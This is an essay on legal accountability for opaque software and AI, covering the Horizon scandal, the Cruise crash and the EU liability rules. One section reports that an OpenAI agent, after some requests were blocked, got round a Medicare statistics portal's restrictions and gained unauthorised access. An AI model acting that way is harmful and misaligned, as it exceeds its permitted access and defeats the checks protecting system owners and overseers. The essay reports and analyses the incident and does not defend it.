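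The Post Office could prosecute people itself, without the police. Before Horizon, courts convicted an average of six subpostmasters or their staff a year. Computer Weekly reports a 766 per cent increase afterwards, which would be about 52 a year.

A defendant could in theory overturn the presumption, but this took evidence that people were unlikely to obtain without access to the computer system, as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* explains. The Post Office controlled that access. It also failed to disclose information that would have alerted subpostmasters to the faults, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. Courts convicted hundreds of people based on Horizon's records. In December 2019 a group of subpostmasters won a High Court case that established that computer errors had caused shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds of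 the convictions.

Horizon was an ordinary program, and engineers could trace a duplicated entry to its cause, but to the subpostmasters, who could not, it was as opaque as any neural network. With a neural network the problem would be worse, because even a prosecutor who disclosed everything might be unable to show the defence why the network had produced its output.

### Whether courts still presume that computers work

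Between January and April 2025, the British government asked for views on the presumption. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) proposed that any reform cover evidence generated by software, expressly including AI and algorithms. Reform would not cover what a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. That boundary is hard to draw, since a breathalyser calculates its reading with software and many phones use neural networks to improve photographs.

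In February 2026 Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have brought back section 69. She argued that advances in AI made the presumption even more dangerous, but withdrew the amendment after the minister signalled a possible way forward (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In March she proposed abolishing the presumption and having rules of court govern how people could challenge computer evidence. Other peers in that debate discussed a government plan to change the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. One complained that the plan would leave the presumption in place, and Baroness Kidron called it a "quick fix" (Parallel Parliament has both the March proposal and the debate). UK Parliament now lists the bill as the Victims and Courts Act 2026, which appears to have left the presumption in place.

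Bringing back section 69 would not have solved the problem for learned systems. Under that section, a court had to decide whether a computer was "operating properly", which is hard to do when nobody wrote down what the program should compute. Suppose a face-recognition program wrongly matches one innocent person in 100,000 with a picture of a suspect. If the police compare the picture with a million people, they should expect about ten false matches. The program may be working as its makers promised, yet a match alone would be weak evidence against anyone. A court therefore needs to know the program's error rate and how the police used the program, as well as whether it was working properly.

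The *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* similarly called both section 69 and the presumption outdated for systems that produce uncertain outputs. It mentioned programs that identify suspects and generative AI that drafts witness statements. Computer Weekly reported that the Law Society, which represents solicitors, asked for regular review of computer systems and disclosure of their technical standards and performance. This approach suits learned systems better because a defendant could use performance figures without understanding the network.

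The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributes the Horizon convictions to deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence. It concedes that changing the presumption of reliability would not stop someone from misleading a court. The change would, however, put more of the burden on the party that has access to the system.

### The Cruise accident

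On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless taxi and fled. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

Engineers from Exponent, a consultancy Cruise hired, found from the car's recordings that its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact because it clears the road, but it was disastrous with a person under the car. A camera had recorded the woman's legs, but the software did not keep track of her. Cruise recalled its 950 cars to change how they respond to a collision. Nobody had to explain a network's parameters to find the cause, because the recordings showed what the software had detected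 and what the car had done next.

The reconstruction worked much better than Cruise's dealings with officials. In meetings the next day, its staff did not tell regulators that the car had dragged the woman. They tried to show this with a video instead, but had trouble with the internet connection. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, which Cruise disputed. The department suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October.

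A law firm that Cruise had hired blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and did not find that staff had meant to deceive anyone. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had given federal investigators a false report, which left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Even perfectly explainable software would not have changed what Cruise's staff chose to tell regulators.

### An agent in a Medicare portal

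On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI AI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent found a way round the portal's restrictions after some of its requests were blocked, Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, OpenAI reviewed its models' activity and discovered the Medicare hack. It notified the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the hack. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September, Australian time (SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026)).

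The known damage was small. OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company's review had found no evidence of access to patient records. Albanese objected to the delay, but according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later reported that emails and texts showed delays in Canberra too.

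OpenAI and Albanese both spoke about the software as though it were the culprit. OpenAI said that "our models took actions we did not intend", and Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Such language can distract from the people who let the agent use the internet and decided how closely to monitor it. Albanese still took his complaint to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

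The government could make the portal safer without knowing why the model behaved as it did. The portal was outdated, and the minister responsible asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform. Moving the data protects only those files. To stop its agents from getting round restrictions on other websites, OpenAI has to change the model or limit what it can do.

### Liability without opening the model

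The law can make a company responsible for a product without requiring anyone to explain how it works. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, lets injured people claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It treats software, including AI, as a product, whether the software runs inside a machine or over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect introduced after the sale by an update under its control.

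Suppose a car that relies on the pedestrian network injures a woman in Lyon. She normally has to prove that she suffered harm, that the car was defective, and that the defect caused the harm. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, so her lawyers do not need a specification of "pedestrian". If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the car's recordings, while protecting trade secrets.

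The court must presume that the car was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The car broke mandatory safety rules intended to prevent this kind of harm.
- The car obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- Technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure, and the woman shows that one is likely.

The rule about complexity matters most for opaque systems. The court can also apply it to the link between defect and harm, and the woman does not have to explain how the network works or why its complexity makes her case hard to prove. The manufacturer can still produce evidence to overturn the presumption. The subpostmasters were in nearly the opposite position, because the burden fell on them even though they had no access to the system.

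Under the directive, though, a manufacturer can still escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence for some products. The makers of a network might argue that nobody could have foreseen its failure on one carnival costume. The woman could reply that everybody knew networks fail on unusual pictures. Courts will also have to decide whether a car that injures far fewer people than human drivers do is defective because it failed to detect one pedestrian.

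The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property and private data, but not a refused loan or a lost job. For some decisions of that kind, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation instead. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a system the Act classes as high-risk, such as one that assesses creditworthiness or job applications. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

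The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for this right and for most duties for high-risk systems to take effect. An amending law has since moved the duties for uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. Because Article 86 applies only to systems that count as high-risk, people will probably not be able to rely on it before then.

Explanations of a network's internal workings are often unreliable, but Article 86 requires a more modest explanation. A bank can say which records it used, what score the system produced, and whether an employee could have overruled the system. A customer who learns that the bank used somebody else's debts can have the mistake corrected even if nobody can say how the network combined the figures, though a customer whose records were right may learn very little.

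Both laws mostly help people after something goes wrong. Audits can find problems earlier, and some legislators want to require them, as in Illinois's Senate Bill 315. An auditor does not have to understand a network to check whether a company ran the tests it says it ran, keeps records of what its agents do, and reports failures promptly. Cooper and colleagues recommend auditing every stage of development instead of only the finished system, which would also help show whose work caused a later failure. But an auditor who depends on the company for fees and information may be reluctant to criticise it, and an audit, like a safety case, can miss dangers that nobody has thought of.

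### Whether compensation is enough

Under strict liability, a company has to pay whenever its product harms someone, so perhaps nobody needs to explain the product. One advantage is that victims do not have to find out which of the many people involved made the mistake. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for such cases because it moves the cost of bad luck from the victims to those best placed to prevent the harm, who then have a reason to take extraordinary care. It also leaves companies free to use an opaque network if it is safer than one that people understand.

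Compensating a victim does not by itself prevent the next failure. Paying the woman in San Francisco could not have stopped Cruise's other cars from dragging somebody else. To prevent that, engineers had to find out that the software had misclassified the collision. Strict liability encourages a company to look for such causes, but it does not ensure that the company will look or that it will succeed. Suppose a fault costs a manufacturer 2 million euros a year in claims and would cost 10 million to correct. If the manufacturer plans to replace the product in three years, it saves 4 million by leaving the fault alone and paying the victims.

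Some companies also cannot pay. In 2024 a cyberattack on MediSecure, an Australian electronic prescription service, exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people. The Cyprus Mail reports that the breach eventually forced the company into administration. And money cannot give back the years that a wrongly convicted subpostmaster spent in prison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* argues that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and so overlook the duty to answer for what happened.

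Under strict liability, victims therefore shouldn't have to wait for an explanation, but companies should still look for one. A law can require companies to compensate the injured at once and still require them to preserve records, report failures and investigate causes. The reporting duty matters most when a failure does little damage. The Medicare incident has no known victims, so strict liability alone would not have required OpenAI to tell anyone about it.
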